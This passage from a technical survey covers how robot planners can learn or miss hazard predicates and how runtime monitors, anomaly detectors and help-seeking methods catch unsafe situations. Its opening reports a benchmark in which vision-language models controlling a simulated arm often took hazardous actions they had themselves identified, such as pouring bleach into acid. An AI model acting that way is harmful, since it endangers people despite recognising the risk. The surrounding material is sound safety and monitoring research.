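A separate rule-writing model can still be useful when the robot's planner is a capable model. In Alt's benchmark, six VLMs took the hazardous action in 14% of episodes when they answered a written question about a robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid releases chlorine gas, poured the bleach, and mentioned the gas in its report.

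In episodes like that, the planner already has the words for a rule and needs only something to enforce it. Alt suggests a monitor that compares each pour or placement with the laboratory's records. A model that only wrote rules would not have the operator urging it to finish the job, but it would probably still miss some hazards, and it could not write rules for those. When the models controlled a robot step by step, they flagged the hazard in only 55% of the unsafe episodes and did not mention it at all in 32%, although some models show little of their reasoning and may have noticed more than they wrote.

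## Can a robot learn new predicates from experience?

A model that writes a predicate in the middle of a task usually has no chance to test it first. In predicate invention, a system creates candidate predicates from recordings of robots or people at work, tests them on the same recordings, and keeps the useful ones. This could give a plan checker predicates that its designers left out. But researchers developed the technique to help robots finish tasks, and predicates that serve that purpose may not help robots avoid harm.

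### Propose, ground, score, keep

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, describe a system, Pix2Pred, that learns from between 3 and 12 demonstrations. Each demonstration is a series of images that show the scene before and after every skill, such as picking up a burger patty or cooking it. The system works in four steps:

1. **Propose.** A VLM receives the images and the names of the skills and objects. It lists every statement that might matter, with synonyms and antonyms. A program replaces the objects with slots, so `on(patty1, grill)` becomes `on(x, y)`.
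2. **Ground.** The VLM labels each proposition in each image as true, false or unknown. The system treats "unknown" as false.
3. **Score.** The system adds one candidate to the vocabulary, learns from the labels when each skill can start and what it changes, and measures how well a planner works with these descriptions.
4. **Keep.** It keeps the candidate that improved the score most and repeats the search until the gains become too small.

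The vision-language model (VLM) often proposes more than 100 predicates. Keeping all of them made the method fail completely, because the skill descriptions then included coincidences from the few demonstrations. With scoring, a Spot robot produced correct plans in 15 of 15 table-clearing tests and 10 of 15 juice-making tests. A VLM that planned directly produced correct plans in 11 and 5, respectively.

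Treating "unknown" as false is convenient for planning but risky for a predicate like `is_hot(stove)`, because a stove whose temperature the camera cannot show would count as not hot. This is safe for `is_cool(stove)`, since the stove would count as not cool until there was evidence that it was.

### Training a classifier without labels

Vision-language models label cluttered scenes unreliably, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, train a classifier for each predicate instead. Their system, UniPred, derives the training labels from a guess about what each skill changes, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

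GPT-4o receives the robot's skills, the known predicates and a few demonstrations, and fills in the missing parts of a PDDL file. This gives each new predicate an effect vector with one entry per skill, which is +1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it doesn't change it. For `hand_empty`, the entry is −1 for picking up a toy, +1 for putting it in a box, and 0 for pushing the box.

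If a skill has effect t = +1 or −1 on a proposition, the classifier should output (1 − t)/2 before the skill and (1 + t)/2 after it. For `hand_empty` and picking, that means 1 before and 0 after. If t is 0, the two outputs only have to match. A wrong guess about an effect, such as that pushing a box empties the hand, usually creates training targets that the classifier cannot all satisfy, so its error stays high. The system reports the error to GPT-4o as a score from 0 to 100 and asks for a better guess. A predicate enters the pool once its error falls below a threshold, typically 0.005.

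Some useful predicates do not fit this scheme. Before wiping a table, the robot must know that no toys are on it, but putting a toy away makes "no toys on the table" true only if it was the last one. UniPred therefore learns `on_table(toy)` and computes "no toys on the table" from its value for every toy. In a simulated version of the task, the robot solved 93.4% of new problems with this feature and none without it. Safety rules need statements of the same form, such as "nobody is near the oven".

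The researchers tested UniPred in five simulated settings and two real ones, with 20 demonstrations for each real setting. The table shows how often each method produced a workable plan from camera images of new scenes. IVNTR, an earlier method, searches for effect vectors without a language model.

| Method | Clearing and wiping a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
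| IVNTR, with UniPred's selection step | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Pix2Pred, given the right predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o planning directly | 4.0% | 14.7% |

Without help, Pix2Pred failed to propose `hand_empty`. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably narrow these gaps. UniPred's advantage over IVNTR was speed. In a simulated tool-matching task, it learned in a little over three hours, compared with twelve and a half for IVNTR.

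Its best classifiers, each tested on 100 real images with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, were right 97% of the time for "in the box" and 88% for `hand_empty`. An error in about one image out of eight is tolerable if the robot can try again, but would be far too frequent for a rule that keeps the robot from burning someone.

### What the score rewards

These systems judge a predicate by how much it helps planning, and none of their scores accounts for harm. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) introduced a score that estimates how long a planner would take to solve the demonstrated tasks with a given set of predicates. Pix2Pred and UniPred use versions of it, as does *ExoPredicator* (2025), which favors predicates that let the planner use less computation to find plans like the successful demonstrations.

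*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses no demonstrations. Its simulated robot tries plans and learns from failures, either when a skill does not work or when all the skills work but the robot misses its goal. Until the robot has found enough successful plans, the score is the share of attempts whose success or failure the learned model predicts correctly, minus a small penalty for each predicate.

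Suppose a robot with a steel gripper moves pans from the stove to the sink, and some of the handles are hot. The gripper closes equally well on hot and cold handles, and every pan reaches the sink. A predicate for heat would not shorten the planner's search or improve any prediction, so neither kind of score would favor keeping it.

Athalye and colleagues' results contain something close to this case. For the burger patty, the VLM proposed `clear`, `cooked`, `cool`, `grilling`, `raw` and `uncook`. The system kept `cooked`, because the goal was a burger with a cooked patty and the VLM could label it accurately, but discarded `cool`, which describes temperature. In another task, boiling a kettle, the system kept only a threshold on one coordinate recorded for the burner, which becomes true when the robot turns the knob. In all three demonstrations, the burner was turned on before the kettle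 was pushed onto it. The learned description made a lit burner a precondition of the push, and nothing in the score favored the safer order of pushing the kettle first.

The theory of planning symbols in *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) explains why this happens. It builds symbols from the states in which each skill can start and the states in which it can end. Those sets are enough to decide whether a plan will run, because a plan runs if every skill can start wherever the previous one may have ended. If the gripper works equally well on a hot handle and a cold one, the two cases fall into the same sets, so symbols that are sufficient for planning cannot be used to write a safety rule about hot handles.

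A property does get a predicate if it stops the robot from achieving a goal. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, some blocks are too heavy to lift, and the robot cannot recognize that some goals are impossible without a predicate for those blocks. Even then, the VLM could not reliably tell wood from metal or black from white, so the researchers colored the blocks green and red. They also had to supply `is_jug_filled` themselves because the VLM misread it too often.

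UniPred would also have trouble learning a predicate for heat. Its training assumes that a predicate changes only when a skill changes it, but a pan cools while the robot is doing something else. Even with a thermal camera, an accurate heat classifier would repeatedly violate this assumption, and its error would probably stay too high for it to enter the pool. If GPT-4o instead guessed that `is_hot(stove)` becomes true when the stove is switched on and false when it is switched off, the classifier would learn to recognize a stove that is on, duplicating `is_switchedon` under a misleading name. UniPred would not learn fragility either, because fragility rarely changes and people have to supply all of UniPred's unchanging predicates.

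### Experience that would produce a hazard predicate

Careful demonstrations are the easiest remedy, because plans score higher when they match what people did. Suppose every demonstrator switches off the stove, waits, and only then moves the pan. Without `is_cool(pan)`, waiting seems to achieve nothing, so the planner skips it. If waiting makes `is_cool(pan)` true and grasping requires it, the planner reproduces all three steps, and the predicate improves the score. UniPred's robot learned in much this way to clear the toys before wiping the table, which keeps it from sweeping them off. However, the precaution has to be a visible step. If a person glances at the pan and decides not to touch it, the recording contains nothing for the system to learn from.

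A robot can also learn predicates from language feedback, as in *InterPreT* (Han and colleagues, 2024). If the owner notices in time and says "stop, that's hot", the robot gets a signal about the hazard even though the grasp would have succeeded.

Another option is to make the hazard stop the robot. If a sensor in the gripper aborts any grasp above 60 °C, hot handles make skills fail, so Liang and colleagues' score can favor keeping a predicate for them. The robot might then learn to recognize a hot pan before touching it, for instance by detecting that it is on a lit burner. However, someone still has to know about the hazard to install the sensor.

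The most general approach is to count harm as failure, but harm is rare and the score weights every attempt equally. Suppose a robot grasps 1,000 pans, 50 of them hot, and never drops one. The table shows how many outcomes the model predicts correctly if it allows every grasp and if it requires `is_cool`.

| What counts as a failed grasp | Every grasp allowed | `is_cool` required |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the pan | 1,000 | 950 |
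| Dropping it or doing harm, if every hot pan does harm | 950 | 1,000 |
| Dropping it or doing harm, if one hot pan in 50 does harm | 999 | 951 |

In the last row, requiring `is_cool` prevents the one harmful grasp but wrongly predicts failure for 49 harmless ones. The predicate improves the score only if a harmful grasp counts more than 49 times as much as an ordinary mistake. That weight may be sensible when the harm is a burned hand, but a person has to choose it.

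The robot also needs harmful examples to learn from. In Liang and colleagues' coffee task, learning began with 800 failed plans and ended eight rounds later with none, after the system had kept 9 of 46 proposed predicates. These failures did no harm in simulation, but a robot could not safely learn about bleach and acid this way in a real kitchen. A simulator with damage scores, such as Balaji and colleagues', can provide harmful examples safely, but only for kinds of damage that someone has programmed. It therefore suits hazards that engineers understand but the robot cannot yet recognize.

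### Experts write the rules, and the robot learns the predicates

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) train their system, NEUPRO, on images of dangerous arrangements, so it does not need accidents to learn from. People write safety rules in first-order logic and mark which rules each scene breaks, and NEUPRO learns to recognize the predicates in those rules.

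Suppose a rule classes a scene as unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person. Image-recognition software finds the objects, and a small neural network estimates that `holding(robot, scissors)` is true to degree 0.9 and `close(scissors, person)` to degree 0.8. NEUPRO multiplies the values for "and", subtracts from 1 for "not", and uses a smooth version of the maximum for "or". The scene is unsafe to degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the experts marked it as unsafe, training raises both estimates. Every operation is differentiable, so a label on the whole scene can correct the network that estimates the individual predicates.

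A label on a safe scene is more ambiguous. If the robot is holding the scissors far from anyone, the product should be near 0, but the label does not show which part is false. Training lowers both estimates, including the correct one for `holding`. Training needs other scenes to correct this, such as ones where the robot holds the scissors close to a person.

Ye and colleagues also introduce REASON, a dataset of images from real robots. It covers seven tasks, such as not holding a hard object over a laptop and not pointing a sharp object at a person, and pairs each image with predicates, rules and safety labels. The table shows how often each method judged a scene correctly.

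| Method | Lowest and highest of the seven tasks | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| NEUPRO | 92% to 100% | 92% |
| A separate classifier for each task | 79% to 98% | – |
| Qwen3.5 | 39% to 80% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 with the rules in its prompt | 39% to 82% | 55% |

The comparison used a small version of the VLM Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models. Qwen3.5 judged scenes with a soft object above a laptop correctly 96% of the time but was always wrong about scenes with a hard object, because it called almost everything safe. NEUPRO got both kinds right every time, using background facts about which objects are hard. Its predicates also worked on new objects and in other tasks. The test of individual predicates used only five images for each, so those results are less certain.

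Ye and colleagues leave the rules to experts because "the normative decision must always come from the responsible institution." This is a good reason to let people decide how close a knife may come to a person. But the rules also fix the vocabulary, since NEUPRO learns only the predicates that appear in them. The researchers acknowledge that the system may miss a hazard if the experts forget it. NEUPRO also judges one still image at a time, so it cannot detect hazards that depend on movement or earlier events.

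Experts could use predicate invention to find gaps in their rules and still decide for themselves which predicates to add. Pix2Pred's discarded candidates are short English words, often a hundred or so per task. A safety engineer who read through them would have come across `cool` and could have restored it.

### Expanding the model when a goal is out of reach

A robot might also discover a missing predicate because it gets stuck. Xiao and colleagues start from an incomplete PDDL model and expand it whenever the robot cannot reach its goal. For "Serve me a hot veggie burger at a desk", a language model writes the goal as

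`∃o, l: burger(o) ∧ veggie(o) ∧ hot(o) ∧ desk(l) ∧ at(o, l)`.

The system compares this with the robot's existing knowledge and lists the missing objects and predicates. The language model then proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps, such as that there is a burger in the fridge or that it is vegetarian. Each hypothesis comes with a condition for checking it. The planner treats an unchecked hypothesis as unknown, penalizes plans that rely on it, and inserts steps that test it. In one case, the hypothesis was that a microwave button added ten seconds of heating. The robot pressed the button, detected an increase of only five seconds, and corrected its model.

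A formal planner using this method succeeded in 93% of runs on five household tasks, each tried three times with a real robot. It succeeded in 27% of runs when it accepted the hypotheses as facts and in none without them. The researchers repeated failed movements and reset the scene after accidents such as dropped objects, so these figures measure planning alone.

This robot learns the predicate "hot" because the person asked for a hot burger. If the person asks it to put the pan in the sink, the goal is `at(pan, sink)`, which the robot can already achieve, so it carries the hot pan over without hypothesizing a predicate for its temperature. Xiao and colleagues state that the instruction has to name the missing predicates, and suggest that a robot could also learn them from failed executions. That would not help here, because the plan succeeds.

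Their paper discusses "silent failures", in which the robot carries out a plan although it is wrong about an object or about what an action does. Testing hypotheses catches some of these, but only when the robot has formed the relevant hypothesis. When a plan succeeds but is dangerous, every precondition holds, every skill works and the robot reaches its goal, so none of the failure signals in these systems would appear. The evidence might be a person's complaint, a smoke alarm or a melted countertop, and somebody has to connect it to the plan before the robot can learn from it.

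Testing can also be dangerous. Xiao and colleagues' robot pressed a switch and went to see whether it controlled the living-room light. The same experiment with an unknown knob on a gas stove could fill the kitchen with gas. Their planner assumes its hypotheses are true and deals with any false ones afterwards, and the researchers warn that it may be too optimistic when risk matters.

An owner can create the missing signal by putting the safety condition in the request. "Put the pan in the sink once it is cool" makes `cool(pan)` part of the goal, so the system has to add the predicate and propose a way to check it. The robot would probably need a thermometer, because its checks rely on cameras. The owner also has to think of the hazard each time, or permanently add the condition to every request that involves a pan.

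## Can a robot notice a situation its vocabulary does not cover?

A plan checker cannot detect by itself that a situation falls outside its vocabulary. The labelling function gives every state of the world a label, so even a situation that nobody modeled, such as a cloth on a stove that is off but still hot, gets an ordinary one. The checker could flag a label that has never occurred, such as one in which the fridge is inside the salmon, but this would detect only odd combinations of predicates it already has.

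A warning has to come from information that the label leaves out. Researchers have tried comparing what happened with what the robot predicted, measuring how unfamiliar a scene looks, querying a language or vision model, and asking a person when the planner is unsure. The checker can treat the warning as one more atomic proposition, `alarm`, which rules can use without naming the hazard. By the criterion for expressible hazards, this helps only as far as `alarm` is true in dangerous states and false in harmless ones that otherwise have the same label.

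### When the outcome does not match the prediction

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) apply this idea to machines whose controllers engineers have proved safe in a mathematical model. Their example is a water tank with capacity m and current level x. The controller sets the flow f, in liters per second, at least once every ε seconds, and may choose any value with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The upper limit ensures that the tank is at most full when the controller next runs. The proof that the tank never overflows assumes that the level changes only through f. A monitor on the real tank therefore checks whether the chosen flow is within the limits and whether the new level is consistent with the model.

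Suppose a 10-liter tank holds 8 liters and the controller picks f = 0.5 for two seconds. The model predicts 9 liters. If the sensor reads 9.4, water is entering from a source outside the model, perhaps a hose. The monitor has no variable for hoses, but it can detect the discrepancy and start a fallback action, such as draining the tank.

The fallback is provably safe only if the real tank cannot deviate too far from the model. A hose running at 0.2 liters per second adds at most 0.4 liters between checks, so the controller can keep that much space free. A fire hose could make the tank overflow before the next check. Mitsch and Platzer state that guarantees are impossible if the deviation has no limit.

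A household planner also predicts effects, so it can make the same comparison. When the robot moves the lamp whose cord has caught on the pitcher, the planner predicts that `is_on(pitcher, table)` will stay true. It becomes false, but the planner can detect this mismatch only after the pitcher has fallen. When the robot puts a cloth on a hot stove, the planner correctly predicts `is_on(cloth, stove)`, so there is no mismatch.

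Planning agents in games use similar tests. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) learns rules about what each action does. It concludes that the world has changed when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when the same state leads to a wrong prediction on more than two visits in a row. Waiting for a second failure filters out chance errors. If a camera misreads one outcome in 100, and the errors are independent, the chance of two misreadings in a row is 1 in 10,000. But a kitchen robot that used this test might have to break two pitchers before it detected a problem. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Soni and colleagues, 2023) reports high detection rates for an agent that plays Monopoly while other people change the rules. Those changes soon affect play, whereas a stove can stay hot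 without affecting anything the planner tracks.

Robot planners mostly use mismatches to detect obstacles to the task. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) counts a situation as novel when a skill fails to have its intended effect on some object. The planner in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) looks for new knowledge when an unexpected situation leaves it without a plan, and continues as usual when the situation does not affect its plan.

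Newer monitors for learned robot controllers have kept this focus. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which is unrelated to the *SENTINEL* framework for household agents. Building it requires only recordings of successful runs and a description of the task. Sentinel raises an alarm when the controller's successive planned movements are inconsistent with one another, or when a VLM judges from the video that the task is not progressing. A robot that smoothly carries a hot pan to the sink would pass both tests.

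A crude model also causes false alarms. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) tested a safety shield that works only while the car's behavior matches a verified model. The driving simulator differed so much from the model that the shield would have been off in most states, so the researchers checked only the most safety-critical part of the comparison. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) measures how much deviation the monitor must accept before real runs of Autoware's driving software fit the model. Accepting more deviation reduces false alarms, but it also hides small deviations that could be the first sign of a real problem.

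### When the scene looks unfamiliar

A robot can also compare the present scene with its past experience. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe a monitor called AESOP. The robot first records observations while it is working normally. A language model turns a description of each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. In the simplest version, the anomaly score of a new observation is

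s = −max cos(new observation, recorded observation),

where the maximum runs over all the recordings. If something very similar is on record, s is close to −1. The researchers compare each recording with all the others and set the alarm threshold so that 95% of them fall below it. About 5% of ordinary observations will therefore raise an alarm, provided that ordinary observations continue to resemble the recorded ones.

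The monitor was tested on simulated driving scenes based on real failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The table compares the monitor with language and vision models that judged each scene directly.

| Method | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of scene descriptions, from Mistral | 95% | 5% |
| Embeddings of scene descriptions, from the smaller MPNet | 69% | 5% |
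| Embeddings of camera images, from CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| The same, with recordings only from other routes | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-3 reasoning step by step | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-4V reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |

The Mistral and MPNet results use correct lists of objects from the simulator, so a real robot with an imperfect object detector would do worse. The fourth row better indicates what happens in a new place. When the recordings came only from routes without anomalies, most ordinary scenes on the remaining routes looked strange. New furniture or a Christmas tree could have the same effect at home. In the text-based tests, accuracy depended more on the variety of the recordings than on their number, so a month of recordings from one tidy kitchen would prepare a robot poorly.

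*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) describes a planner that checks for unfamiliar states before the robot acts. A learned model predicts the state after each possible action, and a second network, trained on the same data, tries to reconstruct the prediction. A poor reconstruction suggests that the state is unlike anything in the training data, so the planner penalizes reconstruction error and favors actions with familiar outcomes. This could keep a robot from entering a strange situation, but only if the predicted state includes the relevant feature. If it leaves out temperature, for example, the check cannot distinguish a hot stove from a cold one.

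### Asking a model whether the scene looks wrong

The GPT-3 method in the table comes from *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023). A program lists the objects in view, and the language model reasons about whether each one might confuse the robot. The paper reports that the model's judgments generally agreed with human reasoning in both driving and object handling. However, an object can endanger a person without confusing the robot, as when a robot correctly recognizes a hot pan but still burns someone with it.

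More recently, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, had three open models label 34,912 frames from robots driving among people and obstacles as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. None of the 96 combinations of model, input and number of past frames recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, about 15 out of 1,419. The highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%.

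The models did better at warning ahead of time. One version of InternVL answered "potentially unsafe" before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. To judge whether a warning was useful, Farooq and colleagues calculated the time the robot needs,

T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin,

and accepted warnings up to five seconds earlier than that. By this measure, only 18 of the 84 warnings were actionable, 15 came too late and 51 came too early. A monitor that warned constantly would also cover all 86 events, and this version labeled only 54% of the frames correctly, so much of its coverage may come from warning too often.

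The three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger ones would probably do much better, since GPT-6 missed few of the hazards in tabletop scenes. The labels in Farooq and colleagues' study also came mainly from distances, which a laser scanner measures directly and a predicate can express, so the study provides little evidence about hazards outside the vocabulary.

### Asking a person when the planner is unsure

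*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four next steps, a program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. The robot acts if only one option is plausible and asks the person to choose if more than one is.

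The cutoff for "plausible" comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only examples with known answers. For each of N example scenarios, the method computes a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct option. To keep the correct option in a share 1 − ε of new cases, it takes the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score as q̂. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

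With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, q̂ is the 341st smallest score. The score of a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 ranks, so the correct option passes the cutoff at least 341 times in 401, or 85%. If q̂ = 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of 0.3 or more. It asks for help when the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, and acts when they get 0.9 and 0.05. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee holds for the specific examples they collected. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because a worse model just leads to more questions.

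In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of cases and completed the task in 76%. It asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose the right plan in 62% of cases.

*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that asks people for help less often than KnowNo. A person writes the mission as an LTL formula whose propositions are whole tasks in English, such as "deliver a bottle of water to the kitchen table". When the language model is unsure how to do one task, a symbolic planner looks for another that also advances the mission, and the robot asks a person only if there is none. For a 90% success target, the robot needed help in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 67% to 81% for KnowNo. However, the formulas may not use the operator `G`, so a rule such as `G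 ¬is_in(fork, microwave)` cannot be part of the mission.

Both guarantees assume that the language model receives a full description of the relevant objects. If the description lists a stove without its temperature, "put the cloth on the stove" may have one obvious answer, and the robot will not ask. The guarantees also assume that new situations come from the same source as the examples. A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios will probably be missing from a set of 400 examples. The 85% guarantee also counts a burned hand as one failure, the same as a bowl in the wrong place.

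### Which hazards each signal could catch

The table applies the four signals to the hazards that are hardest to express as predicates, assuming the robot has an ordinary camera and a wrist force sensor.

| Signal | Heat | Liquids | Fragile things | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outcome | Only after something burns | A cup that suddenly weighs less | A grip that closes too far, often too late | An object that moved by itself |
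| Unfamiliar scene | Smoke or flames | A puddle or leaking bottle | Broken glass | A child, if children are rare in the recordings |
| Opinion of a vision model | Steam or a glowing burner | A full cup near a laptop | A vase at the edge of a table | Anyone in view |
| Unsure planner | If the description mentions heat | If two containers fit the request | If two objects fit the request | If the description mentions the person |

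No signal in the table covers a glass stove top that is off, dark and still hot.

### Unusual things and dangerous things

Sinha and colleagues accept that most unusual things are harmless, so when an alarm flags an unfamiliar scene, they use a language model to judge whether it is dangerous. In one flight, a drone about to land detected a keyboard on the ground, which was not in its recordings. The language model judged the keyboard irrelevant, and the drone landed. In a larger test with written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning ordered a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, did so for 52% and 46%, little better than guessing.

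The opposite error, missing a danger because it is familiar, is harder to fix. Many household dangers are familiar, such as a stove that is hot after every dinner or a child in the kitchen every afternoon. In AESOP, the language model runs only after the anomaly detector has fired, so it never evaluates a familiar danger. Sinha and colleagues assume that the robot was safe in all its recordings, which would make familiarity good evidence of safety. But if a robot has put cloths on a warm stove fifty times without scorching one, those recordings make the next attempt look normal. CORE, the VLM-based system for robots in unfamiliar places, avoids this problem by querying its model every few seconds whether or not the scene is unusual, but this takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm.

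A model's uncertainty is also a poor measure of danger. Farooq and colleagues point out that it means only that the model finds a situation ambiguous. In their test, Qwen was usually more confident when it was right, but InternVL, given only images, tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one step in 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm at 5% of harmless steps. In 100,000 steps, it catches 95 of the 100 hazards and raises 4,995 false alarms. Only 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms are real. The same detector looks far better on a test set where half the cases are hazards, because 95% of its alarms there would be real.

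The next table shows how the result changes with the detector. The combined row assumes that GPT-4 reviews every alarm with the accuracy it had in the air-taxi test and that its errors are independent of the detector's.

| Detector | Hazards caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| The same, with GPT-4 reviewing each alarm | 85 | 500 | 14.5% |
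| 95% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 99% caught, 57% false alarms (unfamiliar routes) | 99 | 56,943 | 0.2% |

The review removes 90% of the false alarms and loses ten real hazards.

A false-alarm rate that is low per step can also be high per run. The plan in which the Spot robot delivered a book had 17 actions. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of steps, the robot would complete such a plan without interruption in 42% of runs (0.95¹⁷). To interrupt at most one harmless run in twenty, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per step. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a monitor for vision-language-action models, therefore counts a successful run as one false alarm if the monitor fires at any time before the time limit.

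A detector whose alarms are 98% false can still be useful if responding takes little time or effort. Such a detector raises about 54 alarms for each hazard it catches. If the robot pauses for five seconds each time, it loses about four and a half minutes, which is worthwhile if it prevents a kitchen fire. If each alarm sends a message to the owner's phone, the owner will soon stop reading them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail, along with incomplete coverage and wrong thresholds. A sensitive detector is better used to slow the robot or trigger a second check, and only alarms that the second check confirms should reach a person.

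### Stop, retreat or ask

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes monitors that stop the robot so that a person can intervene. This works well for a robot that is driving with empty hands, but a household robot often starts processes that continue after it stops.

| What the robot is doing | If it freezes | Safer first move |
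|---|---|---|
| Frying in oil | The oil keeps heating | Switch off the burner |
| Pouring bleach | The bottle keeps emptying | Tip the bottle upright |
| Carrying a full mug past a child | Hot tea stays above the child | Move away, then set the mug down |
| Driving through a doorway | It blocks the way out | Clear the doorway |

Half a liter of oil at 180 °C, on a burner that puts one kilowatt into it, warms by roughly 1 °C per second. It could reach the temperature at which it ignites by itself, around 360 °C, in about three minutes. The seven predicates can express the right response once the checker has the extra proposition:

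`G (alarm → (¬is_switchedon(stove) ∨ X ¬is_switchedon(stove)))`

This requires the stove to be off when the alarm occurs or one step later. The robot does not have to identify what set off the alarm, and a false alarm only delays dinner.

The robot also needs a safe option that is still available after it has decided what to do. AESOP's drone continually plans several escape routes, for example to a field and to a parking lot, that share their first stretch. When the anomaly detector fires, the drone follows this shared stretch, usually slowing down, while a language model decides which route to take. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing place that the model chose. A planner that ignored the model's thinking time succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed the model 1.5 seconds.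 In the researchers' hardware tests, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason step by step, so a drone that relied on it would have to keep its escape routes available for much longer. For a kitchen robot, an equivalent precaution would be to carry a full mug only along routes with a clear surface within reach.

Asking a person adds further delay, so the robot needs a deadline and a default action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the response, its deadline and who has the authority to resolve it. With oil on the stove, the robot might ask the owner and switch off the burner if no answer comes within thirty seconds. The Constraint Space planner can wait because it calls for human help after three rejected plans, before it has started to act. The person also needs better information than the robot has. Someone in the kitchen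 can hold a hand above the stove, but a remote operator who sees only the robot's camera image cannot tell whether the surface is hot.

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the original plan. In an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that needs to set down a mug must find a suitable surface with a clear approach, then check that the mug is stable before continuing. According to the survey, one faulty sensor or model can invalidate both the decision to act and the fallback. Suppose an alarm tells the robot to put down a plastic mug. The nearest clear, flat surface may be a glass stove top that is still hot but that the vocabulary describes only as switched off and empty.
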